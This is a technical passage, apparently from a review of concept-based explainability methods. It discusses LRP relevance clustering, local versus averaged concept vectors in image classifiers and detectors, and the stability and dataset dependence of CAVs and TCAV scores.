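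Dreyer and colleagues then compared relevances with activations. The table shows three of their results for ResNet-18, averaged over layers. Coverage is the percentage of new images that the prototypes assigned to the right class among eight related kinds of animal. The outlier detection score is an AUC in percent, and stability is the cosine similarity, times 100, between prototypes fitted to different parts of the data. The composite version of LRP uses different rules in different layers.

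| Input to the mixture | Coverage | Outlier detection | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε-rule | 66.5 | 78.8 | 90.6 |
| LRP, composite | 56.5 | 73.3 | 99.0 |
| Mean activation | 41.6 | 60.8 | 98.8 |

Relevances separated the classes much better, partly because LRP explains the score of a particular class, so the relevance vector already contains information about that class. Two images with the same activations, (2, 2), would have relevances of (2, 0) and (0, 2) if their classes had weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The comparison is therefore better evidence that relevances describe predictions than that they reveal more about the images. The more successful LRP rule also gave less stable prototypes.

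PCX can also flag images unlike the training data. For networks trained on birds, its average AUC was 98, compared with 92 for a method based on the network's confidence. For networks trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, an existing method called Energy did slightly better. In one failure, PCX accepted a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset as a typical "Windsor tie", because many training images of ties were blurry too. PCX can therefore treat a prediction as typical when it follows a shortcut common in the training data.

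The user has to choose the number of components. More components improved coverage and outlier detection but made the prototypes less stable. Dreyer and colleagues add that the covariances are unreliable when a class has few images.

### Testing a detection for a chosen concept

With CRP and PCX, a person must name the channels. Motzkus and colleagues instead start with a named concept, fit a global concept vector to it, and ask whether the network used that vector in a particular detection. They run LRP back to the vector's layer, project the relevances onto the vector, and then continue LRP to the pixels. For a detected car and a vector for "wheel", the heatmap should highlight the wheels if they helped the network detect the car.

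Motzkus and colleagues point out that the projection changes the total relevance. For example, if it is the usual geometric projection, projecting relevances of (3, 1) onto the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) gives a dot product of 2.6 and projected relevances of (1.56, 2.08). The total falls from 4 to 3.64, while the second channel's relevance more than doubles. The heatmap can show where the concept mattered, but its values are no longer exact shares of the detection score.

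Motzkus and colleagues tested two object detectors and ranked images by the share of relevance that lay along the vector for "wheel". Images with similar shares tended to show wheels of similar size and orientation on similar vehicles. They conclude that the vectors capture particular appearances of a wheel more than the whole concept. Net2Vec's vectors were biased towards large wheels. Their heatmaps usually matched the concept's outline best, although the signal vector did better for "plant". A classifier's accuracy on new images poorly predicted how well its vector's heatmaps matched the concept.

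The method also showed that a detector can use context. When the detector found a person, vectors for "surfboard", "skis" and "stop sign" produced positive relevance on those objects. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the detector uses such cues.

### From clusters to audits

Newer methods add automatic naming or apply the approach to other tasks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) arranges images on a map by the importance of their concepts, so that images the network classified for similar reasons are close together. In one example, the map shows which strategies led the network to mistake other objects for lemons.

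*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) makes a network's channels searchable by name. For each channel, SemanticLens collects about 30 strongly activating images, crops them with CRP, and averages their representations in a model such as CLIP. A user can then search for "watermark" and use CRP to see which classes the matching channels affect.

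In a ResNet-50, channels for palm trees, carts and an "Indian person" were relevant to the "ox" prediction, probably because many training photographs show farmers at work. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues tested the effect of these features with generated pictures that contained them but no ox. Each feature alone had a weak effect, and the ox score still separated these pictures from real ox photographs with an AUC above 0.98. With all three features, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. In an audit of 26 other classes, the network used background or misleading features for every class, such as snow for "shovel".

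SemanticLens depends on a second model, such as CLIP, to interpret the first. If a channel responds to several unrelated things, the average of its examples may not match any name well, and the paper reports this problem for VGG-16. Similar names also don't guarantee similar functions. The stripes of a zebra and of a striped fish may be close in CLIP's embedding space but serve different purposes in a network that has to distinguish the two animals.

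*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extended PCX from classification to object detection and to outlining flooded areas in drone images. For cars, four components corresponded to white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. Because the concept "white vehicle side windows" had unusually high relevance, the method also flagged a roof window that the detector had mistaken for a white car. The researchers describe the four components as strategies the detector had developed. But they chose the number four and computed the relevances in the network's first block, where channels tend to respond to colour and texture. Using relevances from a later layer might have grouped the cars by shape or viewpoint.

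### What relevance clusters miss

Clusters of relevances inherit any errors of the attribution method. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and two inputs that contributed 5 and −4.9. The basic LRP rule divides each contribution by their sum, 0.1, and assigns the inputs relevances of 50 and −49. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to prevent such extremes. If that number is 0.1, the relevances become 25 and −24.5. For their network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a third rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and would give 2 and −1. The activations are the same under all three rules, but a clustering method would receive very different vectors.

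Researchers have not found one LRP rule that is best for every purpose. Heydari and colleagues removed channels in order of relevance and found that the ε-rule identified influential channels better than the other rules they tried. They also note that other rules do better in tests that compare heatmaps with the outlines of objects.

Even perfect relevances would describe only how the network reached a particular output. Suppose nearby cars have activations of (2, 5, 0) and distant cars (2, 0, 5), and the score for "car" depends only on the first channel, with a weight of 1. All the cars then have relevances of (2, 0, 0) and form a single cluster, although the network encodes nearby and distant cars differently. Local concept vectors could keep the two groups apart. The difference may also matter for another output, such as an estimate of distance, but that output's relevances would have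 to be computed and clustered separately.

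## How much is lost when local vectors are averaged

For example, a layer might have two channels, where nearby cars have activation (1, 0), distant cars have (0, 1), and the background has (1, 1) in some places and (0, 0) in others. A position belongs to the predicted mask if the weighted sum of its activations is above zero. The local vector (2, −3) detects nearby cars and (−3, 2) detects distant ones, but their mean, (−0.5, −0.5), detects neither.

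| Activation | Sum with (2, −3) | Sum with (−3, 2) | Sum with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby car (1, 0) | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Distant car (0, 1) | −3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Background (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Background (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fitting one vector to all the cars together would not help, because it would need two positive weights to detect both kinds of car, and the background at (1, 1) would then have a positive sum too. Adding a constant $b$ does not solve the problem. Detecting both kinds of car requires $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, and excluding the background at (0, 0) requires $b \le 0$. Together these conditions give $w_1 + w_2 + b > -b \ge 0$, so the background at (1, 1) is still in the mask. Marking every position that either local vector detects gives the right mask, as would a region with a curved boundary.

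In the earlier three-channel example, a joint fit could detect both kinds of car even though the mean missed the distant ones. So a global mean can perform badly either because averaging missed a good single direction or because no such direction exists. Net2Vec fits one vector to all the images directly, so comparing it with the global mean helps distinguish these cases.

### From local vectors to the global mean

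Mikriukov and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 with six networks and 3,212 masks from MS COCO. The masks cover 19 concepts: people, eight kinds of vehicle and ten kinds of animal. The table gives each network's IoU, averaged over the layers they compared (two in Swin and three in each of the others). "Cluster" means the best-matching cluster-level vector.

| Network | Local | Cluster | Net2Vec | Global mean | Net2Vec, 16 channels | Single channel |
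|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| EfficientNet | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| DETR | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ViT | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Swin | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Across all 17 layers, the average falls from 0.63 for local vectors to 0.31 for their global mean. Net2Vec also uses one vector per concept but reaches 0.47. A better single vector was therefore available, so about half of the drop comes from averaging.

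The rest of the drop is probably larger than the loss from using a single direction. Each local vector is scored on the same image that supplied its mask, so it can rely on details that would not help in any other image. Mikriukov and colleagues also fitted local vectors to 165 photographs of capybaras, an animal that none of the networks had learned to recognise. The vectors outlined capybaras better than the COCO objects in 41 of 42 layers. In DETR, the IoU was between 0.83 and 0.91 for capybaras and between 0.64 and 0.75 for COCO objects. The capybara photographs are mostly simple close-ups, so a high local score can mean that an object is easy to separate from its surroundings, even if the network has no concept of it.

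The global mean scored below Net2Vec in every layer, by an average of 0.10 in the three purely convolutional networks and 0.24 in the three with transformer layers. The most extreme case was "person" in Swin's last layer, where the global mean scored 0.01, compared with an average of 0.54 for the local vectors, 0.57 for Net2Vec and 0.21 for the best single channel. Marking the whole image would almost certainly have scored higher, because the IoU would then equal the person's share of the image. The global mean's masks must therefore have been empty or in the wrong place nearly every time.

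The averaged weights may still contain information even when a mask is empty. If all the sums in an image are negative, the mask will be empty even if they are highest on the person. A cut-off suited to the averaged vector might recover some of these masks, but Mikriukov and colleagues used the same cut-off for every method.

### Choosing the best-matching cluster

Cluster-level vectors did better than Net2Vec in 13 of the 17 layers, with an overall average of 0.50 against 0.47. The exceptions were one of ViT's earlier layers and the last layers of DETR, ViT and Swin. This suggests that averaging local vectors within a few clusters can preserve information that is lost when all of them are averaged together.

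Mikriukov and colleagues do not explain how they chose the best-matching cluster for each image. If they kept whichever cluster-level vector agreed best with the true mask, they selected the vector using the same mask it was supposed to predict. Choosing the cluster nearest to the image's local vector would also require the true mask, because fitting the local vector requires it.

Such a choice can raise the score even when the clusters mean nothing. Suppose there are several equally good vectors, and the IoU of each one on a given image is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, independently of the others. Every vector then averages 0.45, but the best of $k$ vectors averages

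$$0.3 + 0.3\,\frac{k}{k+1}$$

which is 0.50 for two vectors and 0.55 for five. Real cluster-level vectors would agree more with one another, so the gain would be smaller. But the advantage over Net2Vec is only 0.03, and there may have been many vectors to choose from. Mikriukov and colleagues write that they took the cluster-level vectors from the trees built on all concepts together, which had about 17 to 21 clusters each.

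The scores in EfficientNet's last layer are also odd, because the cluster-level vectors scored higher than the local vectors, with 0.60 against 0.57 for people and 0.63 against 0.58 for animals. Mikriukov and colleagues present the local scores as the maximum that the averaged vectors could achieve, which would be true if each local vector had the weights with the highest IoU for its image. Some local vectors must therefore have missed those weights, either because training stopped too early or because the loss does not measure IoU exactly.

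Net2Vec also beat the local vectors for animals in that layer, with 0.64, and it involves no choice of clusters, so this excess is not evidence of how they chose the clusters. The excess means that the supposed maximum is too low in some late layers, so the table may understate how much averaging loses there.

A fairer test would fix the rule before anyone looks at the true mask. The rule could mark every position that any of the concept's cluster-level vectors detects, as in the example with two channels. One could also fit Net2Vec several times, each time on a random subset of the images, and allow the same choice among the resulting vectors. If the cluster-level vectors still performed better, the grouping of the images would be a more convincing explanation.

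### Purity and nearest neighbours

If local vectors mainly reflected their concept, clustering the vectors of many concepts together would group them by concept. Mikriukov and colleagues tested this with 50 random selections of images. They also retrieved the nearest neighbours of every local vector and checked whether they showed the same concept. The retrieval score in the table is the mean average precision for the five nearest neighbours, which is high when neighbours of the same concept come first. The ranges cover the layers tested in each network. PASCAL VOC has 20 concepts.

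| Network | Purity, COCO | Purity, PASCAL VOC | Retrieval, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.52–0.65 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.25–0.38 | 0.31–0.40 |
| EfficientNet | 0.27–0.47 | 0.28–0.60 | 0.34–0.61 |
| DETR | 0.22–0.48 | 0.30–0.68 | 0.39–0.73 |
| ViT | 0.25–0.45 | 0.26–0.63 | 0.28–0.56 |
| Swin | 0.46–0.61 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.58–0.70 |

The clusters carry information about concepts, but most are heavily mixed. In DETR's last layer, overall purity was 0.22, while large clusters formed at random from 19 equally common concepts would have a purity not far above 1/19, or 0.05. With an overall purity of 0.22, clusters that passed the program's purity threshold of 0.8 contained at most 0.22/0.8, or 28 percent, of the vectors. The other 72 percent or more were in clusters that stopped splitting because of their size.

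Mikriukov and colleagues also report that over 20 percent of the nearest neighbours belonged to a different concept. In DETR's best layer, the retrieval score was 0.92 for people but 0.68 for vehicles and 0.71 for animals. The number of examples may explain part of this difference, because the collection had 500 masks of people but averaged about 200 per kind of vehicle and 110 per kind of animal.

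Accurate masks and pure clusters do not necessarily occur in the same layer. Between DETR's second and last encoder layers, the IoU of local vectors fell only from 0.68 to 0.64, while purity fell from 0.48 to 0.22. Swin's last layer had the purest clusters, yet its global means were among the worst. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that Net2Vec and the global mean should perform similarly when a concept is densely packed in one region. If so, concepts would be most scattered in Swin's last layer, where the gap between the two methods was largest, at 0.34. Its pure clusters show that local vectors can be easy to tell apart by concept even when their global mean performs poorly.

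Some of what averaging removes is probably noise. In 2023, Mikriukov and colleagues named new masks by a vote among the five nearest local vectors. This gave F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.87, slightly lower than with cluster means, even though individual vectors contain more detail.

### Concepts with overlapping vectors

Purity is low partly because the local vectors separate some concepts poorly. In all six networks, they poorly separated cars, trucks and buses from one another, buses from trains, and cats from dogs. On a scale where higher values mean better separation from all other concepts, cars, trucks and buses scored between 0.04 and 0.15, while zebras scored between 0.36 and 0.78.

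Mikriukov and colleagues examined the images in the mixed vehicle clusters and found that annotators had sometimes given the same object different labels. COCO's "truck" label also covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, so some trucks look much more like cars than like other trucks. Clustering only these three kinds of vehicle in the 2023 version gave 18 clusters with a purity of 0.77, and one of the car clusters contained pickups. They recommend dividing "truck" into narrower categories. The overlap may therefore reflect a problem with the labels, and it might be sensible for a network to place pickups near cars.

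Other overlaps are harder to explain by the objects' appearance. Boats and elephants had low separation in EfficientNet, MobileNetV3 and Swin, which Mikriukov and colleagues attribute to water in the pictures. People and horses overlapped in EfficientNet, MobileNetV3 and DETR, probably because they often appear together.

Water could have this effect even if a network clearly distinguishes boats from elephants. Suppose channel 1 responds to boats, channel 2 to elephants and channel 3 to water. The local vectors that separate each object from the water around it might be (1, 0, −3) for a boat and (0, 1, −3) for an elephant. Their cosine similarity is 0.9 because both have a large negative weight on the water channel.

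Separation is a poor measure of whether a network recognises a concept. Capybaras had separation scores of 0.35 to 0.74, far above the 0.07 to 0.22 for cats, although the networks had learned about cats and not about capybaras. The capybara pictures also come from a separate collection, so their style may set them apart. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that overlapping vectors may lead to detection errors, but they leave comparing unusual local vectors with the network's mistakes to future work.

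### Why the 2023 results looked better

The 2023 results were much more favourable to averaging than the 2025 results. In one layer of YOLOv5, the global mean had a higher IoU than Net2Vec in six of seven result columns. Its average IoU was 0.58, and Net2Vec's was 0.50. Purity was between 0.84 and 0.91 in YOLOv5 and SSD, another object detector. In 2025, the global mean scored between 0.32 and 0.36 in YOLOv5, and purity was between 0.31 and 0.43.

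The number of concepts explains much of the fall in purity. A cluster is no longer split once it holds about 5 percent of all vectors. With the six concepts of the 2023 naming test (cars, motorcycles, airplanes, cats, horses and elephants), each concept would make up 17 percent of the vectors, so a mixed cluster could be split several times before reaching that limit. With 19 equally common concepts, each makes up 5.3 percent, so splitting stops at roughly the size of a whole concept, and a cluster that is half cats and half dogs can remain. The six concepts also leave out most of the easily confused pairs.

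The 2023 tests left out very small objects, while the 2025 tests on COCO included them. Small objects are harder to outline, but this alone is unlikely to explain the change in the global mean's IoU, because it should have lowered Net2Vec's IoU as well. Net2Vec averaged 0.50 in 2023 and scored close to that in YOLOv5 in 2025, at 0.43 to 0.50.

The choice of threshold may have contributed. In 2023, Mikriukov and colleagues reported the highest IoU that each method achieved at any threshold, and in 2025 they fixed the threshold at one half, where the weighted sum is zero. With the mean vector from the earlier three-channel example, thresholding the weighted sum at zero misses the distant cars, but thresholding it at −0.85 finds every car and no background. Choosing the threshold afterwards can therefore hide a loss caused by averaging. Net2Vec should benefit less from this choice, because its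 training already adjusts the weights for a fixed threshold.

A 2023 result counts against this explanation, because the global mean apparently did not need a carefully chosen threshold. Mikriukov and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of IoU against threshold, which is large if a vector works at many thresholds. The global mean scored 0.30 on average and Net2Vec 0.18, and the global mean scored higher in all seven columns.

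The change of loss is another possible cause. Without the penalties of the 2023 version, weights that matter little for one image can remain in its vector and enter the mean. The two versions also used different layers of YOLOv5. Mikriukov and colleagues did not vary the loss alone, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed.

A later experiment also suggests that the result depends on the fitting procedure. In April 2025, Schwalbe and colleagues compared the global mean with Net2Vec again, using PASCAL VOC and 50 ImageNet classes. They fitted both kinds of vector with a weighted cross-entropy that includes the usual logarithms. The mean was slightly better at every depth, scoring 0.27 against 0.23 in early layers, 0.40 against 0.38 in middle layers and 0.48 against 0.45 in late ones.

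| Comparison | Loss for the local vectors | Global mean | Net2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one YOLOv5 layer | absolute error with penalties | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 2025, six networks | Net2Vec's loss without logarithms | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| April 2025, seven networks, late layers | weighted cross-entropy | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The number of images may also matter. Schwalbe and colleagues used only 10 to 50 training images per concept and tested the vectors on other images. With so few examples, a joint fit can pick up accidental features of the training set, and averaging many separate fits may cancel some of them. Training for longer did not change their result. The IoUs had standard deviations of about 0.25 across concepts and networks, so a difference of 0.03 is small. But these results make it hard to conclude that averaging generally causes a loss as large as the one in the six-network comparison.

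### Whether the clusters are sub-concepts

The main example of a sub-concept is distance. In both versions, Mikriukov and colleagues clustered the local vectors for cars in YOLOv5 and found groups of nearby, middle-distance and distant cars. In 2025, they found the same three groups in DETR but only the nearby and middle-distance ones in the four classifiers. They suggest the classifiers lack a distant group because ImageNet photographs usually show large objects and the deep layers of classifiers have coarse grids.

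The number of groups is weak evidence, because Mikriukov and colleagues chose by hand where to cut each tree. Cars occur at every distance, so their vectors may form a continuous band, which a clustering algorithm would still divide. If points are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in the middle reduces the variance within groups by 75 percent, even though there are no natural groups. The vectors may well vary with distance, but this does not show that the network has three separate notions of a car.

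Object size could also produce clusters through the fitting procedure. Suppose a layer has 256 channels, and one of them has an activation of 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere. If all the other weights are zero, the part of the 2023 loss that depends on this channel's weight $v$ is

$$s\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big) + \frac{2v}{256}$$

where $s$ is the car's share of the image. A larger weight reduces the error on the car but increases the penalty. For a car that fills half the image, the loss is lowest at a weight of about 4.1. For one that fills 5 percent, the best weight is about 1.4, because the same penalty buys a much smaller reduction in error.

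In this example, the network encodes both cars identically and both vectors give the same mask, but the vectors are 2.7 apart. The clustering method would treat them as different because it takes length into account. The groups found in 2023 could therefore partly reflect the penalty. This explanation does not apply directly to the 2025 version, which has no penalty and still produced groups by distance. Measuring how well mask area alone predicts a car's cluster would show how closely the groups follow size.

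The two-dimensional maps are weaker evidence of separate groups than they seem. Many concepts took several oval clouds to fit, but a single curved band would too. However, the groups of cars cannot be the result of distortion by the mapping, because they came from clustering the original vectors.

Label errors are unlikely to explain the groups of cars either, but they can create small, odd clusters. In the 2023 version, the images that repeatedly ended up in small or mixed clusters in both YOLOv5 and SSD mostly showed small or partly hidden objects, or only a small part of the concept. Averaging over such images may discard mistakes and poor views along with rare variants.

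Background is the most serious alternative explanation for the clusters that Mikriukov and colleagues found for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing. Lee and colleagues present a hierarchy of classes built by clustering concept vectors from the last layer of a ResNet. It seems to group classes by how similar their typical backgrounds look, whereas WordNet's hierarchy is zoological. This example concerns whole classes, so it doesn't show what separates skiers from surfers, but it makes an effect of background more plausible.

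### What background randomisation would show

Natural photographs cannot settle this question, because skiers are nearly always on snow and surfers nearly always at the sea. Pasting each person onto both backgrounds and fitting new local vectors would separate the two influences. Suppose one channel then had these weights:

| | Snow | Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Skier | 6 | 2 |
| Surfer | 5 | 1 |

Ordinary photographs would include only the skier on snow and the surfer at sea, with weights of 6 and 1. In the full table, changing the person shifts the weight by 1 and changing the background shifts it by 4, so the background accounts for 94 percent of the variance in the four values. The difference of 5 between the two ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence of two sub-concepts. If the same pattern held across the other channels, the clusters would mainly separate snow from sea. The case for sub-concepts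 would be much stronger if skiers still formed one group and surfers another on every background.

Schwalbe and colleagues carried out part of this experiment. They fitted vectors to objects on their original backgrounds, on other photographs, on mosaics of several photographs and on artificially generated scenes. The vectors for a given concept differed clearly between these backgrounds. The differences were largest for local vectors, and averaging removed most of them. Much of what a global mean loses may therefore be information about the surroundings of individual objects. Losing this information makes it harder to search for similar scenes, but may help someone who wants a vector for the object alone.

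They also tested global vectors trained on random backgrounds. These vectors outlined objects better on new backgrounds and lost little or no accuracy on the original ones. Using 4, 8 or 32 backgrounds per object instead of one brought no improvement. The many different objects in the training set already provide variety for a global vector. A test of sub-concepts would still need several backgrounds per object to separate the effect of the object from that of its background.

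Schwalbe and colleagues did not cluster the new local vectors, so they did not test whether the groups of skiers, surfers or distant cars still appear. Distant cars are also small in the image, so besides changing the background, one would have to paste the same car at several sizes onto the same road. If enlarging the car moved its vector from the "distant" group to the "nearby" group, the groups would reflect size in the image, and the network would not need to represent distance to produce them.

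## Whether a concept vector stays the same when data, seed or layer changes

A user who repeats an analysis with new random images, another dataset or a neighbouring layer will get a somewhat different concept vector. Part of the difference is sampling noise, which shrinks as the user adds images. The rest remains however many images there are. If two independent fits in the same layer produce vectors $v_A$ and $v_B$, with averages $\bar v_A$ and $\bar v_B$ over many repetitions, their expected squared distance is

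$$\mathbb{E}\lVert v_A - v_B\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar v_A - \bar v_B\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Var}(v_A) + \operatorname{Var}(v_B)$$

where the variance of a vector is the sum of the variances of its weights. More images reduce the two variances. They do not remove the first term if the two datasets or procedures lead to different vectors on average.

### Repeating the fit

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, trained each CAV 15 times from different starting conditions. They used three object detectors and three classifiers, with 80 training images per concept. They defined stability as

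$$S = \overline{F1} \times \overline{\cos}$$

where $\overline{F1}$ is the average F1 score on 20 other images per concept and $\overline{\cos}$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of runs. Both factors are necessary because a vector can be the same every time and still fail to detect the concept. In the last tested layer of ResNet-50, vectors with one weight per position had a similarity of 0.98 but an F1 score of only 0.42. With three equally common concepts, answering "yes" to every image would score 0.5.

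The table shows their results for YOLOv5. The last column gives the highest stability among the ten tested layers.

| Weights in the vector | Similarity, first layer | F1, first layer | Stability, first layer | Highest stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per channel | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| One per position | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| One per channel and position | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

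The original TCAV uses the form in the last row, which has by far the most weights, so 80 images are too few to determine many of them well. Averaging each channel over the grid first makes the result much more repeatable.

Using more than 40 to 60 images per concept usually brought only small gains. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend that range in their results and at least 60 images in their conclusion. For the detectors, however, the examples were patches of heads, torsos and legs pasted onto random noise. Natural photographs vary more, so they may require more examples.

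### Adding random images

Concept images are scarce, but random images are easy to collect. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, therefore kept the concept images fixed and studied what happens as the number of random images, $N$, grows. For logistic regression, they proved that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

so the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$. The proof assumes that the vector approaches some limit $v_\infty$ and establishes how fast it does so. It does not show that the limit represents the concept well.

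They then fitted 50 CAVs at each of several values of $N$ between 10 and 300, and repeated this ten times. The concepts for the image networks were stripes, zigzags and dots. They fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$ to the measured variances. The table gives the curves for one ResNet-50 layer and what they imply.

| Method | Fitted variance | At 300 random images | Reduction from doubling to 600 |
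|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.126 | 10% |
| SVM | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.498 | 1% |
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.035 | 35% |

Wenkmann and Garreau describe the variance as roughly proportional to $1/N$, but the constant $b$ matters a lot in practice. For the SVM, it accounts for nearly all the variance at 300 images, so doubling $N$ would barely reduce the variance, whereas an exact $1/N$ relationship would halve it. If these vectors have length 1, their variance equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between runs, so two SVM vectors for the same concept would have a similarity of only about 0.5.

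Randomness in training the classifier could contribute to the constant. Wenkmann and Garreau varied the seed for logistic regression and found almost no effect, but only in a small network that predicts income from tabular data. *E-TCAV* (2026) attributes the commonly observed variability of TCAV scores to the choice of classifier and reports much lower variance with signal vectors than with an SVM.

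Adding concept images also made the vectors more stable. But Wenkmann and Garreau point out that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

### Why TCAV scores can stay noisy

Wenkmann and Garreau found that a TCAV score may keep fluctuating after its concept vector has stabilized. In ResNet-50 with logistic regression, the fitted curves for the score's standard deviation level off at about 0.04 and 0.02 in the two layers, which would rarely change a conclusion. In the income network with an SVM, one curve levels off at about 0.31, so a score of 0.7 in one run could easily be 0.4 in the next.

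The cause is that TCAV counts only the sign of each directional derivative. In *α-TCAV*, Ekkehard Schnoor and colleagues model the derivative for one image as a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of images used to fit the vector. The probability that it is positive is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The variance of the vote is $p(1-p)$. If $\mu$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, the image counts as positive in 84 percent of runs with 100 images and 98 percent with 400. If the concept is neutral, so that $\mu = 0$, the probability stays at one half and the variance at 1/4 for any $N$. The derivative gets closer to zero, but its sign is still random.

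Testing more zebra photographs doesn't necessarily help either. They are all tested against the same concept vector, so a small change in its direction can flip the result for many borderline photographs at once.

Kim and colleagues had dealt with noise by averaging the scores of many vectors. Schnoor and colleagues instead fit one vector to all the images and replace the yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the derivative and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the vote changes around zero. They recommend two settings:

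$$\alpha^{\dagger} = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}, \qquad \alpha^{*} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}}$$

With $\alpha^{\dagger}$, the vote is the probability that the concept's true effect is positive, assuming positive and negative effects were equally plausible beforehand. With $\alpha^{*}$, the vote has the same mean as an average over $s$ separate vectors. The table applies these formulas to a single image, with $s = 5$. For the "clear concept", $\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma$ is 2.

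| Method | Standard deviation, neutral concept | Mean, clear concept |
|---|---|---|
| One vector, yes-or-no vote | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Average over five vectors | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Smooth vote, $\alpha^{\dagger}$ | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Smooth vote, $\alpha^{*}$ | 0.18 | 0.81 |

None of these standard deviations depends on $N$. Smoothing reduces the noise for a neutral concept, but at the recommended settings adding images does not remove the rest, because $\alpha$ grows as the derivative shrinks. With a fixed $\alpha$, the vote would settle at one half. The table also shows that reducing the noise makes a clear effect look weaker.

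The two papers conflict on how to divide a fixed number of random images among concept vectors. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several vectors with fewer images each for stable TCAV scores, and one vector with as many images as possible when the vector itself matters. Schnoor and colleagues recommend a single vector in both cases. In their model, the smooth score with $\alpha^{*}$ has the same mean as the average score over several vectors and no larger variance, provided the user can estimate the vector's uncertainty.

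They tested this on a ResNet-18 with ten bird species and ten attributes, redrawing the example images 250 times in each setting. The smooth score with $\alpha^{*}$ varied least. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so someone who only wants to know which concepts matter most would gain little from it.

The bird test also revealed an error that more images cannot remove. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a vector fitted to all the photographs partly represents the species. Schnoor and colleagues compared the scores with those from a reference vector that contrasts birds only within each species. More images reduced the variance, but the error relative to this reference rose slightly for some smooth scores because the fitted vector still mixed attribute and species.

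### Choosing a different dataset

A concept vector can change much more when its examples come from a different dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same ResNet-18 scene classifier with examples from two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). For each of 32 concepts, they fitted one CAV to each dataset. The cosine similarity between the two CAVs averaged only about 0.08 and was slightly negative for "rock", although the CAVs detected their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal.

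The vectors in these results could differ even if the network has only one notion of a rock. Suppose two channels both respond to rocks, but the first also responds to buildings and the second to water. In a collection with many buildings, the best vector might be close to (0, 1), and in one with many lakes, close to (1, 0). These vectors are perpendicular, but each can detect rocks. Testing each vector on the other collection would show whether it still detects rocks there. Comparing two vectors fitted to separate halves of the same collection would show how much of the difference is sampling noise.

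Network Dissection also gave very different labels to 60 of 123 channels when the dataset changed from ADE20k to Pascal. One channel's label changed from "pool table" to "horse". Another method predicts the network's output from a weighted list of labelled concepts. For a hockey arena, its main concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. Explanations can only use concepts that the dataset contains, and the same concept can be much more common in one dataset than in another. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images and 0.5 percent of the ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data.

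A concept vector can depend as much on the images without the concept as on those with it. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested concepts that doctors use to diagnose melanoma on a ResNet-50 trained on skin photographs. When the contrast images were random, the CAVs for medical concepts were only 50 to 65 percent accurate. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to 60 to 75 percent, but vectors with opposite meanings then often became each other's closest match. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular structures and zero or negative similarities with all the others.

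A shared contrast set can produce this effect. Suppose regular vascular structures have a mean activation of (1, 0), irregular ones (−1, 0), and random images (0, 0). Subtracting the random images' mean gives concept vectors that point in opposite directions. If images without vascular structures have a mean of (0, −2), subtracting that mean instead gives (1, 2) and (−1, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Both vectors then mostly represent the presence of vascular structures. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that they could not interpret the TCAV scores of medical vectors made with either contrast set.

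### Learnable concepts and readable explanations

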